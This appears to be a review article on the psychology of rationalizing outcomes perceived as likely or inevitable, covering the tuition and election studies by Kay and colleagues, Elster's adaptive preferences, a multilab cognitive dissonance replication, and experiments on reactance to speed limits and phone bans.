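# Psychological rationalization of outcomes perceived as inevitable

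## Expecting, liking and rationalizing an outcome

People often think better of an outcome once they expect it and see no way to stop it. Social psychologists call this rationalization, or anticipatory rationalization when the outcome has not happened yet. Thinking less of something good that has become unlikely is commonly called "sour grapes", after the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Thinking better of something unwelcome that has become likely is called "sweet lemons". Most of the experiments concern public matters such as elections, fees and traffic laws.

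Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, gave 203 Stanford undergraduates a short statement about tuition over the next three years. Some students read about a very large increase, others about a small one or a decrease, with the chance of the change given as 20, 50 or 80 percent. All of them then rated, on a 15-point scale, how desirable the change would be for them personally. Among students who read about a very large increase, those given a higher chance of it minded it less, even though they were told nothing about what the money would buy.

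Kay and colleagues asked students for a rating but not for their reasons, so we can only guess at what those were. Students may have thought of smaller classes, better teachers or a degree that carries more weight. Since each student saw only one percentage, the finding is a difference between groups of students, not an observed change in any individual's opinion.

### Four judgments about one outcome

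The student can judge separately how likely the increase is, how desirable it would be, how dangerous it would be, and how responsible she is for it. She may come to like the increase and still expect it to force some of her classmates out of the university. A trustee who voted for it may agree with her about how likely, desirable and dangerous it is, and differ from her only in having helped cause it.

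Likelihood and desirability are the easiest pair to confuse. If *p* is the probability of the increase and *L* is what the student loses if it happens, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. When *p* rises from 20 to 80 percent, her expected loss quadruples, which is a good reason to start saving, but *L* stays the same. Kay and colleagues asked their students about *L*, how bad the increase would be if it happened, so the percentage should have made no difference to their answers.

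Danger involves a separate probability, the chance of serious harm if the outcome occurs. "This will probably happen" and "this will probably hurt people if it happens" are therefore different claims, and a person can change her view of one without changing her view of the other. Responsibility also differs from what Kay and colleagues call motivational involvement, which is how much an outcome matters to the person judging it. A large tuition increase mattered a lot to the students, but they were not responsible for it. The tuition study is therefore evidence about how people judge the desirability of outcomes they are not responsible for, and it did not measure danger.

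### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" can mean that an outcome is certain to happen, that nobody can reverse it afterwards, or that the speaker has no influence over it. Suppose the trustees approve the fee increase for next autumn. The increase is now certain, but a later board can reverse it. A first-year student has no influence over it, though the chair of the board might. A week before the vote, when the odds were 80 percent, the increase was not yet certain, but the student had just as little influence over it.

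Perceived inevitability is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever one does, whether or not the belief is true. It combines certainty with lack of influence, but does not require the outcome to be irreversible. Experimenters have sometimes used different distinctions. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) studied how people respond to restrictions on their freedom, and called a restriction absolute when it is complete, certain and permanent. A ban on driving by elderly people would not be absolute if some of them could still drive, if it still needed approval, if it were hard to enforce, or if its opponents might get it repealed. This definition includes permanence and does not treat a person's own influence separately. A finding about absolute restrictions may therefore depend on their completeness, certainty or permanence.

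### Rationalization and cognitive dissonance

Rationalization is coming to see something as more acceptable without a new reason that bears on its merits. Laurin and colleagues use the word similarly, for a range of processes that make a thing more palatable. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) uses it more narrowly, for cases in which a person acts and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. For example, a man shoots someone and concludes from this that the victim had threatened his life. In *What kind of rationalization is system justification?*, Laurin and Jettinghoff (2020) noted that psychologists had used the word both for explaining one's own conduct and for taking too favorable a view of the world one lives in.

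The narrower use belongs to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs, wishes or actions that conflict, and people may reduce it by changing one of them. A past action can't be changed, so only the belief or the wish can. In the classic experiment, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. In another study, bettors rated their horse's chances higher after betting on it.

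These cases all start from something the person did, because the conflict is between her conduct and her views, and she must be able to see the conduct as hers. Levy (2020), in *Rationalization enables cooperation and cultural evolution*, recalls the experiments in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Some were paid, while others were only asked, in a way that was hard to refuse but left them feeling that they had agreed freely. The unpaid group moved their opinions towards the essay. The paid group did not, since they could explain the essay by the money.

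Kay and colleagues observe that dissonance researchers had generally studied outcomes for which people were personally responsible, and justifications that came afterwards. The student facing a tuition increase is not responsible for it, and it has not happened yet. If she comes to view the increase more favorably, a conflict with her own past choice cannot be the explanation, at least not in any obvious way.

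Another possible explanation is coping. People who cannot prevent a bad outcome can make it less painful to anticipate. Kay and colleagues also draw on McGuire and McGuire, who proposed in 1991 that a person's beliefs are connected, so that when an event seems more likely, the person thinks of more of its good consequences and fewer of its bad ones. They also draw on system justification, the proposed motive to see the social arrangements one lives under as fair. Laurin and Jettinghoff suggest that dissonance could still explain the effect if people are rationalizing their own failure to resist. A student who did nothing about the increase can make sense of her inaction by deciding that the increase is not so bad.

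That last idea can be tested. If it is right, a student who marched against the increase and lost should feel no need to like it, because she has no inaction to explain. On the coping account, she should feel that need as much as anyone. Kay and colleagues concede that their experiments reveal little about the mental process involved, and the tuition ratings fit either account.

### Adjusting to facts and adapting to them

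Many changes people make in response to a likely outcome are sensible and are not rationalization. The student may change her plans by looking for a job, applying for aid or giving up a planned term abroad. She may also view the increase more favorably because she has learned something about its merits, such as reading in the university's budget that half the new money will go to scholarships.

Changes in what a person wants are harder to classify. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) examined cases in which limits on people's choices shape their preferences. He was criticizing utilitarianism insofar as it measures welfare by the satisfaction of wants. His chapter "Sour grapes" discusses a fox who thinks some grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he cannot have them. The fox seems to lose nothing by being kept from the grapes, but an opinion formed this way is a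 poor justification for keeping him away. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

Elster contrasts them with character planning, in which a person, such as a Stoic or a Buddhist, sees the limits on her options and deliberately reshapes her wants to fit. The fox's wants are changed by a drive that works, as Elster puts it, "behind the back". Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition adds that the fox has also made an error of fact, because the grapes are not sour. He could have stopped wanting them without making any mistake. For the student, the counterpart would be to say, "This increase is bad for me, it is coming, and I am going to stop letting it spoil my year." She would still judge the increase to be bad while working on her distress. Elster warns that such self-management has limits, and he thought his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about it.

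The contrast between adaptive and deliberately planned preferences is intuitive but hard to define. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster and rejects each as it stands. The first is that adaptive preferences have causes, but deliberate planning has causes too. The second is that they form unconsciously, which is also true of the wish to eat or sleep. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about what to want, shape planned ones. Colburn challenges this version with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want to be obedient. Her wish to have only obedient desires leads her to suppress, without noticing, her reluctance to wash the dishes. A higher-order preference shapes what she wants, but she hardly seems free.

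Colburn's own answer is covert influence, meaning that a preference is adaptive in the objectionable sense when the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. The fox could not sincerely keep calling the grapes sour while admitting that he does so because they hang too high. Likewise, the student would find it awkward to say, "I think this increase is a good idea, and I think so because it is going to happen." Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the resulting preferences, and argues that they are coherent after planning but not after sour grapes. A student who praises her own university's increase but deplores the same increase elsewhere would be an example of this incoherence. Colburn thinks that this emphasis on content misses some forms of adaptation, and he may be right, but an outsider can spot inconsistency much more easily than a hidden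 cause.

### Can rationalization be rational?

Cushman's defense of rationalization starts from the fact that instincts, habits and social norms guide behavior alongside reasoning. These often carry useful information that the person has never put into words. In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman who follows the custom and then concludes that she avoided the fish because they are dangerous has invented a reason. But the invented belief is true and useful, because she now knows not to feed the fish to someone who is ill. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. He considers it rational both in the sense that it is beneficial on average and in the sense that it approximates a sound inference from an action to the beliefs and desires that would have produced it.

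Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Rationalization in the pejorative sense*, reply that this is not what people usually mean by "rationalization". In their example, Dana receives $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that a cashier who cannot count should not be selling newspapers, and that last week's paper was damp anyway. She then keeps the money, though she would have condemned anyone else for doing so. Her reasoning came before she decided to keep the money and gave her permission to do it. She is also hard to argue with, because her stated reasons do not motivate her, and if someone refutes one she will find another.

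In his response, Cushman accepts a distinction between self-serving rationalization, like Dana's, which generally makes reasoning worse, and self-benefitting rationalization, which generally improves it. He leaves to future experiments the question of how often the second kind occurs. He also grants that the effects in standard laboratory studies are usually quite small. In one study, experimenters tricked people into believing they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and their preferences moved by 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman thinks the effects are small because such experiments deliberately use choices from which there is nothing to learn.

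His defense does not easily apply to outcomes that other people impose. The Fijian woman's custom had generations of experience behind it, but the student has taken no action that she could learn from. She might infer that the trustees must have their reasons, and sometimes that inference is fair. But as Laurin and Jettinghoff point out, someone honestly trying to work out why people in charge act as they do should find unflattering reasons about as readily as flattering ones. If the student only ever finds flattering ones, she is not relying on inference alone.

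### A test

One way to test for rationalization is to change only the probability of an outcome, giving people no new information about its merits, and see whether their evaluation changes. The tuition experiment comes close to this test, but people can infer something about the merits from the probability itself. The statement attributed the forecast to national trends and Stanford's economic situation, so a student who read "80 percent" might have inferred that the university badly needed the money.

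Laurin and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since readers might infer that a law is good because it is sure to pass. They told 258 residents of the United States about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read that the ban concerned the United States and half that it concerned India. Readers could draw the same inference in both versions, but their judgments shifted with the ban's certainty only when it would apply to them. This makes inference alone a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Americans may trust their own legislators' judgment more than that of India's.

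Outside the laboratory, one can reverse the test by considering how someone would react if the expected outcome were cancelled. If the trustees drop the planned increase, a student who had found real merits in it should be a little sorry. If she is simply relieved and gives no more thought to the smaller classes, she was probably rationalizing. The increase might still have been a good idea, since the test concerns how she formed her opinion, not whether it was correct.

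People who build advanced AI may also believe that it will arrive whatever they do. Does that belief lead them to view AI more favorably, and to worry less about its dangers than the evidence warrants?

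## Experiments in which likely outcomes look better

Psychologists have known since at least 1960 that people tend to like what they expect. That year, William McGuire compared people's ratings of how true and how desirable 48 statements were, and found an average correlation of .40, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 1975, Eiser and Eiser found an average correlation of .54 for 39 possible future events. Granberg and Brent found a correlation of .51 between expecting Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter to win the 1980 American presidential election and preferring that candidate. Kay and colleagues, who review these studies, point out that such correlations don't show whether expectations influence preferences or the reverse.

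Wishful thinking would produce the same numbers as rationalization. A voter who wants Reagan to win may talk herself into expecting it, whereas a voter who rationalizes comes to think better of Reagan because she expects him to win. A third factor might also shape both her preference and her expectation. If she lives in a town full of Reagan supporters, she hears her neighbors praise him and sees his name on their lawns, and may end up both liking him and expecting him to win.

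Comparing people's views before and after an election helps a little, because it shows that the result came before the change in views. Granberg and Nanneman found that voters liked Reagan more right after he won in 1980, and liked Carter less after he lost. Beasley and Joslyn found that people whose candidate had lost went on to rate the winner higher and the loser lower. But voters may be reacting to other things that happen around an election, such as changes in how the press covers the winner, or what the winner and loser say and do in public after the result.

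A better method is to change people's expectations and leave everything else alone. When McGuire led people to think an event was more likely in a 1960 experiment, they also rated it as more desirable, as they did, to a lesser extent, a second event that followed logically from the first. However, he did not properly test welcome and unwelcome events separately. This matters because losing interest in a job after hearing that the competition is strong is a familiar reaction, while growing fonder of a pay cut because it looks probable is more surprising.

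### The rationalization postulate

McGuire and McGuire stated the idea precisely in 1991 as the rationalization postulate. People should judge an event more desirable when it comes to seem more likely, and less desirable when it comes to seem less likely. The postulate covers both good and bad events. On a graph of desirability against likelihood, the lines for a tax cut and a tax rise would both slope upwards, with the line for the tax rise lower.

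The McGuires tested their idea that people think of more good consequences and fewer bad ones when an event is more likely. They asked people to write down the consequences of a range of attractive and unattractive events, then counted how many of the consequences were desirable and how many were not. According to Kay and colleagues, the counts showed no evidence of rationalization for any type of event.

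Kay and colleagues suspect that the events were too dull. One was a substantial increase in admission prices for major sports events, which few undergraduates would care much about. On this view, the postulate holds only where motivational involvement is high, because people have no reason to rationalize an outcome they don't care about. This is compatible with the McGuires' theory, in which beliefs about things close to a person's own life are more tightly connected, so a change in one is more likely to change the others. But this explanation came after the prediction had failed, so it needed its own test.

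A 1982 study by Tom Pyszczynski had already given some support to the idea that likely outcomes look better. People with a relatively high chance of winning a lottery found the prize more attractive than people with a relatively low chance did, but only if the prize was large. Pyszczynski concluded that people play down the appeal of a good thing they are unlikely to get, so that missing it will disappoint them less. This is the "sour grapes" effect. The study gives little support to "sweet lemons", in which people come to see a likely bad outcome more favorably, because no one in it faced anything unpleasant. Kay and colleagues thought that the size of the stakes might matter more than whether the outcome was pleasant, and that people might see a large punishment as less bad when it is likely, just as they see a large prize as less attractive when it is unlikely.

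### Voters in the week before Bush and Gore

Their first study took place in the week before the American presidential election of November 7, 2000, between Al Gore and George W. Bush. They asked 288 people at San Francisco airport, at a shopping mall in Palo Alto and on the Stanford campus to fill in a short survey. Of the 286 who gave their political affiliation, 115 were Democrats, 83 were Republicans, and 88 were independent, nonpartisan or undecided.

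The survey began with a forecast from experts at Stanford, Harvard, Gallup and the Brookings Institute, who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within one percentage point. Each person read one of five versions, which predicted that Gore would win by 51 percent to 43, that Gore would win by 49 to 45, that the two would tie at 47 percent each, that Bush would win by 49 to 45, or that Bush would win by 51 to 43. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable a Gore presidency and a Bush presidency would each be for them.

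The researchers had made up the forecasts and decided which voters got each one, so the voters' wishes could not have produced the forecasts. Wishful thinking therefore cannot explain any difference in ratings between versions.

Republicans rated Bush higher the better his chances looked. They also rated Gore higher when Gore was ahead, which is the sweet lemon effect. Democrats rated Gore lower when he was behind and Bush slightly higher when Bush was ahead, though the trend for Bush fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Nonpartisans showed no reliable trend for either candidate.

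Kay and colleagues took the contrast between partisans and nonpartisans as evidence that involvement matters. But they didn't measure how much participants cared about the election, and someone who identifies with neither party can still care a great deal. They also asked for party affiliation at the end of the survey, after the forecast. A lukewarm Republican who had just read that Gore was eight points ahead might have ticked "Independent" and been counted as a nonpartisan.

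They raise a more serious problem themselves, which is that the first study cannot separate the effect of likelihood from the effect of popularity. A reader who sees a forecast of 51 to 43 learns both that Gore will probably win and that more people prefer him. Other people's opinions are a powerful influence, and a voter may reasonably wonder whether she has misjudged a candidate whom half the country likes.

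### Students and their tuition

The second study, with the 203 Stanford undergraduates, was designed to avoid these problems. The forecast concerned a decision by the university's trustees, so students could not infer from "80 percent likely" what other students wanted. Everyone filled in the form anonymously and at the same time in a large group, so they had less reason to give answers that would please a researcher. The researchers also varied the stakes by describing the tuition change as either very large or very small.

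Kay and colleagues combined the three percentages with large and small increases and decreases to make twelve versions. Students preferred decreases to increases. When a large change was more likely, they minded an increase less and liked a decrease more. The percentage hardly affected their ratings of small changes.

The table gives the strength of the trend for each group in both studies. Kay and colleagues reported it as an F value, which compares the trend with the ordinary scatter in people's answers. A larger F is clearer evidence of a trend, but F also depends on the number of people, so groups of different sizes are hard to compare. The last column therefore converts each F value into a correlation using the formula *r* = √(*F* / (*F* + *df*)), where *df* is the number of people in the group minus the number of versions they were divided among. This correlation shows the size of a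 trend but not its direction.

| Group and outcome | Predicted pattern | F | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans rating Bush | sour grapes | 16.37 | .42 |
| Republicans rating Gore | sweet lemon | 16.82 | .42 |
| Democrats rating Gore | sour grapes | 6.00 | .23 |
| Democrats rating Bush | sweet lemon | 16.83 as printed, about 3.3 if *p* = .07 | .36 or .17 |
| Nonpartisans rating Bush | none | 1.48 | .13 |
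| Nonpartisans rating Gore | none | 0.95 | .11 |
| Students, large decrease | sour grapes | 37.75 | .68 |
| Students, large increase | sweet lemon | 16.24 | .48 |
| Students, small decrease | none | 0.25 | .08 |
| Students, small increase | none | 0.18 | .06 |

The fourth row contains an error from the published article. For Democrats rating Bush, Kay and colleagues printed an F of 16.83 and a *p* value of .07, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 7 times in 100. These numbers cannot both be right, because with that many people an F of 16.83 would give a *p* well below .001, and a *p* of .07 corresponds to an F of about 3.3. They describe the Democrats' trend as "modest" and only marginally significant, so the *p* value is probably correct and the F is the misprint. The printed F is also suspiciously close to the 16.82 reported for Republicans rating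 Gore.

If so, the Democrats' trends were not much stronger than the nonpartisans', and the claim that only partisans rationalize depends largely on 83 Republicans, or about 17 for each version of the forecast. A direct test of whether the groups differed was just statistically significant for ratings of Bush and just short of significance for ratings of Gore.

Some of the tuition study's statistics also do not fit together. For increases, Kay and colleagues reported an F of 1.36 with a *p* below .001 for the difference between large and small changes, but an F that low would give a *p* of about .25. This mismatch matters little, since nobody doubts that students dislike a large increase more than a small one. The F of 37.75 for large decreases is more puzzling. When all decreases were analyzed together, the stated likelihood had no significant overall effect on ratings, and the difference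 in its effect between large and small decreases was only just significant. These results and the F of 37.75 could both be correct if students disagreed far more about small decreases than about large ones. Otherwise, one of the figures is wrong. The evidence that ratings rose with likelihood is therefore better than the evidence on how much they rose.

### How likely did the students think it was?

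To check whether students believed the stated chances, Kay and colleagues showed the same statements to another 183 Stanford students and asked them how likely the change was, on a scale from 1 to 9. They did not ask the students in the main study because the question might have aroused suspicion. The average answers were 4.26 for a stated chance of 20 percent, 4.63 for 50 percent and 6.00 for 80 percent.

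So raising the stated likelihood from 20 to 50 percent changed students' beliefs very little, and even at 80 percent their average rating was only one point above the middle of the scale. Whatever percentage they read, they thought tuition increases fairly likely (6.24) and decreases fairly unlikely (3.64). That gap is larger than the difference in ratings between a stated 20 percent and a stated 80 percent. Stanford students who read that a very large tuition cut was 80 percent likely presumably doubted it.

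If such a small shift in belief was enough to affect the ratings, the effect may be quite strong. However, none of these students thought the change was inevitable. They had read only that it might happen, with odds that they partly discounted, and nobody had told them that objecting would be useless.

The forecasts in the election study contained no probabilities, but an eight-point lead predicted by experts who are never off by more than a point makes a win practically certain to anyone who believes it. Kay and colleagues report no check of whether people believed it. Even if they did, the people surveyed could still vote. The two studies tested a rise in probability somewhere in the middle of the range, so applying their results to outcomes that people regard as settled requires assuming that outcomes keep looking better as they approach certainty.

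Students thought that a very large change would affect them more than a very small one, with averages of 6.53 and 5.41 on a 9-point scale, so the description did alter how much they cared. But it also altered the size of the change, so this check on the stakes doesn't separate the effect of caring more from the effect of size. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further experiments to separate them.

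Students may have taken a likely tuition increase as a sign that the university needed the money. A student who reads that a large decrease is unlikely may likewise conclude that the university cannot afford it, and that she would lose good teachers or library hours if it happened. A very small change would affect neither the teachers nor the library. These inferences would produce the whole pattern without any rationalization, since desirability would rise with likelihood for large increases and large decreases but stay flat for small changes. Kay and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking how desirable the change would be for the student personally, rather than for the university, but a student who expects her own teachers to leave has a personal reason to dislike the cut.

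### Bandwagons, underdogs and dread

Several other theories also predict how people will respond when an outcome becomes more likely. The best known is the bandwagon effect, in which people move towards the leading candidate because others support him. Both the bandwagon effect and sweet-lemon rationalization predict that partisans will warm to the other side's candidate when he is ahead, but they make different predictions about people with no strong preference. These people have no disappointment to soften, but they should be the easiest to sway with news that Bush is popular. A bandwagon effect should therefore have moved nonpartisans at least as much as partisans, but in the Bush-Gore study nonpartisans did not move reliably.

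This is only modest evidence against the bandwagon theory, because with 88 nonpartisans spread over five forecasts, a mild bandwagon effect could easily have gone undetected. The tuition study is stronger evidence because there was no crowd to follow. Kay and colleagues themselves say the bandwagon theory received partial support.

Other theories predict movement in the opposite direction. Some political scientists have described an underdog effect, in which voters warm to the candidate who is behind. Reactance, the motive to restore a threatened freedom, should make a good thing more attractive as it becomes harder to get. Festinger and others found that believers may become more devoted to their cause after its prophecy fails. Theories of conflict between groups suggest that partisans who are losing a close race will think even worse of the other side. Kay and colleagues found no sign of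 these effects. The Republicans in their study thought better of Gore when he was ahead, and less of their own candidate when he was behind.

Elster and the economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1992 that people savor likely good events and dread likely bad ones. This fits everyday experience, since a dental appointment is worse to think about the day before than a month before. Their proposal seems to contradict the sweet lemon effect, and Kay and colleagues concluded that their participants did not appear to dread the bad outcomes.

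They asked how desirable an outcome would be if it happened, not how much people dreaded it while waiting. When the chance of a large increase goes from 20 to 80 percent, a student may dread it more and still decide that it would be bearable. If rationalization is a way of coping, the students who dread the increase most have the strongest reason to tell themselves that it will not be so bad. To find out whether dread and sweet lemons exclude each other, one would have to ask the same people both questions.

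### Has anyone repeated the study?

There appears to be no published direct replication of the 2002 study, meaning a repeat of either experiment with the same method and new participants. FORRT, an organization that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps a public database of replication attempts. Its page for *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, where Kay and colleagues published their study, lists 24 original studies from the journal, but not theirs. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the database covers more than 4,400 findings but is not complete, so an attempt may be missing from it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons later found related shifts in opinion about traffic laws, but they used different methods and asked a different question.

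In *Outcome Awareness of Rationalization*, a plan registered before data collection, Jettinghoff and Laurin (2022) proposed to measure changes in individual people's opinions, which Kay and colleagues did not observe. Three hundred Americans would say what they thought about politicians being rich, then read that members of Congress are much wealthier than the typical American, that this has been so for at least a century, and that it is unlikely to change. They would then answer the same questions again and try to recall their first answers, with extra money for accuracy. Jettinghoff and Laurin predicted that people who had become more favorable would be largely unaware of the change.

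The plan contains no results, but its design is useful because it would detect rationalization in individual people as it happens and show whether they notice it. However, everyone reads the same article, so nobody reads that politicians' wealth is about to change. If opinions improve, the cause might be that the wealth gap seems permanent, or something else in the article. Two unrelated topics, space exploration and social media, would help detect a general drift in people's answers but would not distinguish between these explanations. A stronger study would measure each person twice, as Jettinghoff and Laurin planned, and vary the likelihood, as Kay and colleagues did.

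### The dissonance replication

A much larger study has tested a related effect, in which people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinions move towards the essay's position. After the early experiments with paid and unpaid writers, researchers dropped the money and instead varied how free people felt to refuse. This method, called induced compliance, became the most common way of studying cognitive dissonance. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Experts reviewed and approved the design before the researchers collected any data.

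They modeled it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had asked students to argue for a ban on alcohol on campus. That experiment had only ten students in each group and found a difference of 2.40 standard deviations, whereas effects in social psychology are usually below half a standard deviation.

In nearly all the laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition. Students read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase, had enough arguments against it, and now wanted arguments in favor. The experimenter told one group to begin. The experimenter stressed to a second group that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group heard the same speech about free choice but wrote about other policies they would like future committees to look into. Everyone wrote for up to five minutes, then rated their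 agreement with a tuition increase from 1 to 9. Most had already answered the same question at least a week earlier.

Students who heard the speech about free choice felt freer to refuse than those who had only received instructions (6.50 against 4.44 on a 9-point scale). But the speech had no effect on their opinions. Students who wrote in favor of the increase after hearing the speech gave it an average rating of 2.60, compared with 2.66 for those who wrote under instruction. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the margin of error allowed for an effect of at most about 0.04 standard deviations in the predicted direction.

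Writing the essay did make a small difference. Students who had written about other policies rated the tuition increase 2.14 on the 9-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than those who had argued for it. Over the week or more between the two ratings, both groups that had argued for the increase became more favorable by about one point, while students who had written about other policies became more favorable by about half a point. Arguing for higher tuition therefore raised ratings by roughly half a point, but students remained firmly against it.

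Festinger originally proposed that inconsistency is uncomfortable with or without a free choice, and the essay effect could be a sign of that discomfort. Students who argued against their own opinions reported more discomfort and conflict than those who had not. But among those who had been free to refuse, the ones who felt worst ended up liking the tuition increase least, although by Festinger's reasoning they had the most reason to change their minds. A simpler explanation is that the students spent five minutes thinking up arguments for higher tuition and found some of them convincing.

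### The dispute over it

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, report and answer criticisms of the study's methods from supporters of the theory. The main one came from Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who noted that students in the low-choice group had felt moderately free, near the middle of the scale, so dissonance might have changed their opinions too. The two critics also thought that the essays were too long, that an unrelated task at the start could have weakened the effect, and that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic.

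A second group of critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalyzed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024). They looked at how free the students said they had felt, rather than which instructions they had received. Among students who argued for the increase, only those who reported a lot of freedom brought their opinions into line with the essay, as dissonance theory would predict.

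Sleegers and colleagues reply that feeling free and being persuaded could easily be linked even if neither caused the other. A student who strongly opposes higher tuition may resent having to argue for it, and so say that she did not feel free, and she is also unlikely to change her mind. They also found nine earlier experiments in which the low-choice group felt even freer than theirs, yet the researchers took the results as support for dissonance. They add that people are nearly always busy with something, so if a few minutes of the task at the start can remove dissonance, there cannot be much of it in ordinary life. The pandemic, they argue, should also have disrupted the effect of writing the essay, but that effect remained.

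The objection about choice is the strongest of these, but whether it succeeds depends on how dissonance varies with perceived freedom. If dissonance grows steadily as people feel freer, a two-point gap between the groups should have produced some difference in their opinions. If it reaches full strength once people feel moderately free, both groups may have been above that threshold, in which case the comparison could not have found an effect. Sleegers and colleagues note that researchers have defended both views for decades without settling the question, and they do not claim to have disproved the theory.

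They also replied by examining 104 earlier experiments that had used the same kind of essay. Half had 13.5 people or fewer per condition, and none had more than 70. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. A simple comparison needs 86 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Small experiments often miss real effects, and those that find something tend to exaggerate it, because only large differences reach statistical significance in small samples. If journals mostly publish positive results, the evidence for an effect can look much stronger than it is.

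None of this directly tests whether people think better of likely outcomes. The replication had students argue for an increase they opposed, and tested whether doing so freely would change their minds. Kay and colleagues' students only read a forecast, so either effect could be real without the other.

The replication weakens one possible explanation of Kay and colleagues' results, that people come to like an outcome in order to excuse their failure to resist it. If free choice makes no difference when students actively argue for higher tuition, it is harder to believe that merely doing nothing about it would trouble them enough to change their opinions. The essay effect suggests another explanation, that a forecast might lead people to think of reasons why the outcome could be all right, and that they could persuade themselves this way, as the essay writers may have done. The McGuires had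 proposed this, but their counts of the consequences that people came up with did not support it.

Kay and colleagues also had a small sample. They divided 203 students among twelve versions, which left about 17 per version, hardly more than in a typical dissonance experiment. Repeating the tuition study with 86 students per version would need about a thousand students. The repeat could also include a version in which the trustees have already voted, to see how the ratings change when the increase is certain.

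## Certain, probable or already in force

Some people resist a change they dislike instead of coming to accept it. The psychologist Jack Brehm described this response in 1966 and called it reactance, the motive to restore a threatened freedom. The freedom can be as small as smoking on a restaurant patio, as long as people believe they have it. When someone threatens it, they value it more, oppose the restriction, and may do the forbidden thing on purpose.

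Laurin and colleagues recount an early experiment in which Brehm and three co-workers offered people a record as a gift. People who learned that they could not have one of the records, and had to choose another, rated the unavailable one as much more desirable. A sour grapes response would have made it less desirable to them.

Decades of experiments have shown people both rationalizing restrictions and resisting them. Laurin and colleagues noticed that people in dissonance research had usually done something they could not undo, while people in reactance research could nearly always get around the restriction. Someone who could not have a record as a gift could buy it in a shop, and someone who resented a bossy health message could ignore it. Laurin and colleagues therefore predicted that people would rationalize absolute restrictions, meaning complete, certain and permanent ones, and resist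 the rest.

### Speed limits and phone bans

Unlike the tuition study, their first experiment included a change that was sure to happen. They asked 76 undergraduates about lower speed limits in cities. Everyone read that experts thought lower limits would improve safety, and a control group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and said how often they drove in the city.

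Students who read that the law was certain viewed lower limits more favorably than the control group did, while those who read that it was likely but still faced a vote viewed them less favorably. The wording had a clear effect in both directions among frequent drivers (standardized coefficients of 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the likely one), but no reliable effect among students who rarely drove. This fits the idea that people rationalize or resist only what matters to them.

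For the students as a whole, the comparisons with the control group were borderline, with a *p* value of .04 for the certain law and .06 for the likely one. The second figure may be too low. Laurin and colleagues reported coefficients of 0.26 and −0.18 for the two comparisons, with *t* values of 2.09 and 1.95. Dividing a coefficient by its *t* value gives its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. In a regression like this one, the two standard errors should be almost equal, but they are 0.12 and 0.09. If the −0.18 is right and the *t* value is the misprint, *p* is closer to .15. There is stronger evidence that the wording had some effect, with a *p* value of .003 when all three groups are compared.

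In the second experiment, on phone use while driving, Americans read about either their own country or India. A control group read only about the dangers of using a phone while driving. The others also read about a government plan to ban it. Some read that the ban was certain, some that there was a quite small chance officials would vote it down, and some that there was a reasonable chance they would. Everyone then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

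The Indian version tested whether readers merely infer that a law sure to pass must be a good one. Similar reasoning could explain the resistance in the first experiment, since a law that might fail evidently has opponents, which is some reason to doubt it. If inference alone explained the results, answers should depend on how certain the law is to pass in both versions.

The ban's certainty affected readers' answers only when the text was about the United States. Readers who expected a certain ban at home thought phoning while driving was less important than readers of the same text about India did. Those who expected a likely ban at home thought it was more important than the India readers did, whether the ban's chance of defeat was small or reasonable. The control groups gave similar answers for the two countries.

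Americans may trust their own legislators more, but the comparison is also weak because a ban in India gives an American driver no reason to prepare for it. A driver who learns that she will lose the use of her phone has reason to picture her commute without it, and perhaps to plan to call before she sets off. She can then honestly say that a ban would bother her less. Adjusting to facts in this way might explain some of the softening towards the certain ban. It can't explain why a very likely ban made phoning seem more important, since planning ahead is sensible in that case too.

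The *p* value of an F test depends on the test's degrees of freedom, which is one when comparing two groups and three when comparing four. Laurin and colleagues reported three for every comparison in this experiment, including those between two groups. The table shows how the *p* values change if the F values are right and the degrees of freedom should have been one.

| Comparison | F | *p* as printed | *p* with one degree of freedom |
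|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ban, United States against India | 10.92 | below .001 | .001 |
| Very likely ban, United States against India | 4.45 | .005 | .04 |
| Somewhat likely ban, United States against India | 4.62 | .004 | .03 |
| Certain American ban against control | 3.55 | .02 | .06 |
| Very likely American ban against control | 2.77 | .04 | .10 |
| Somewhat likely American ban against control | 5.46 | .001 | .02 |

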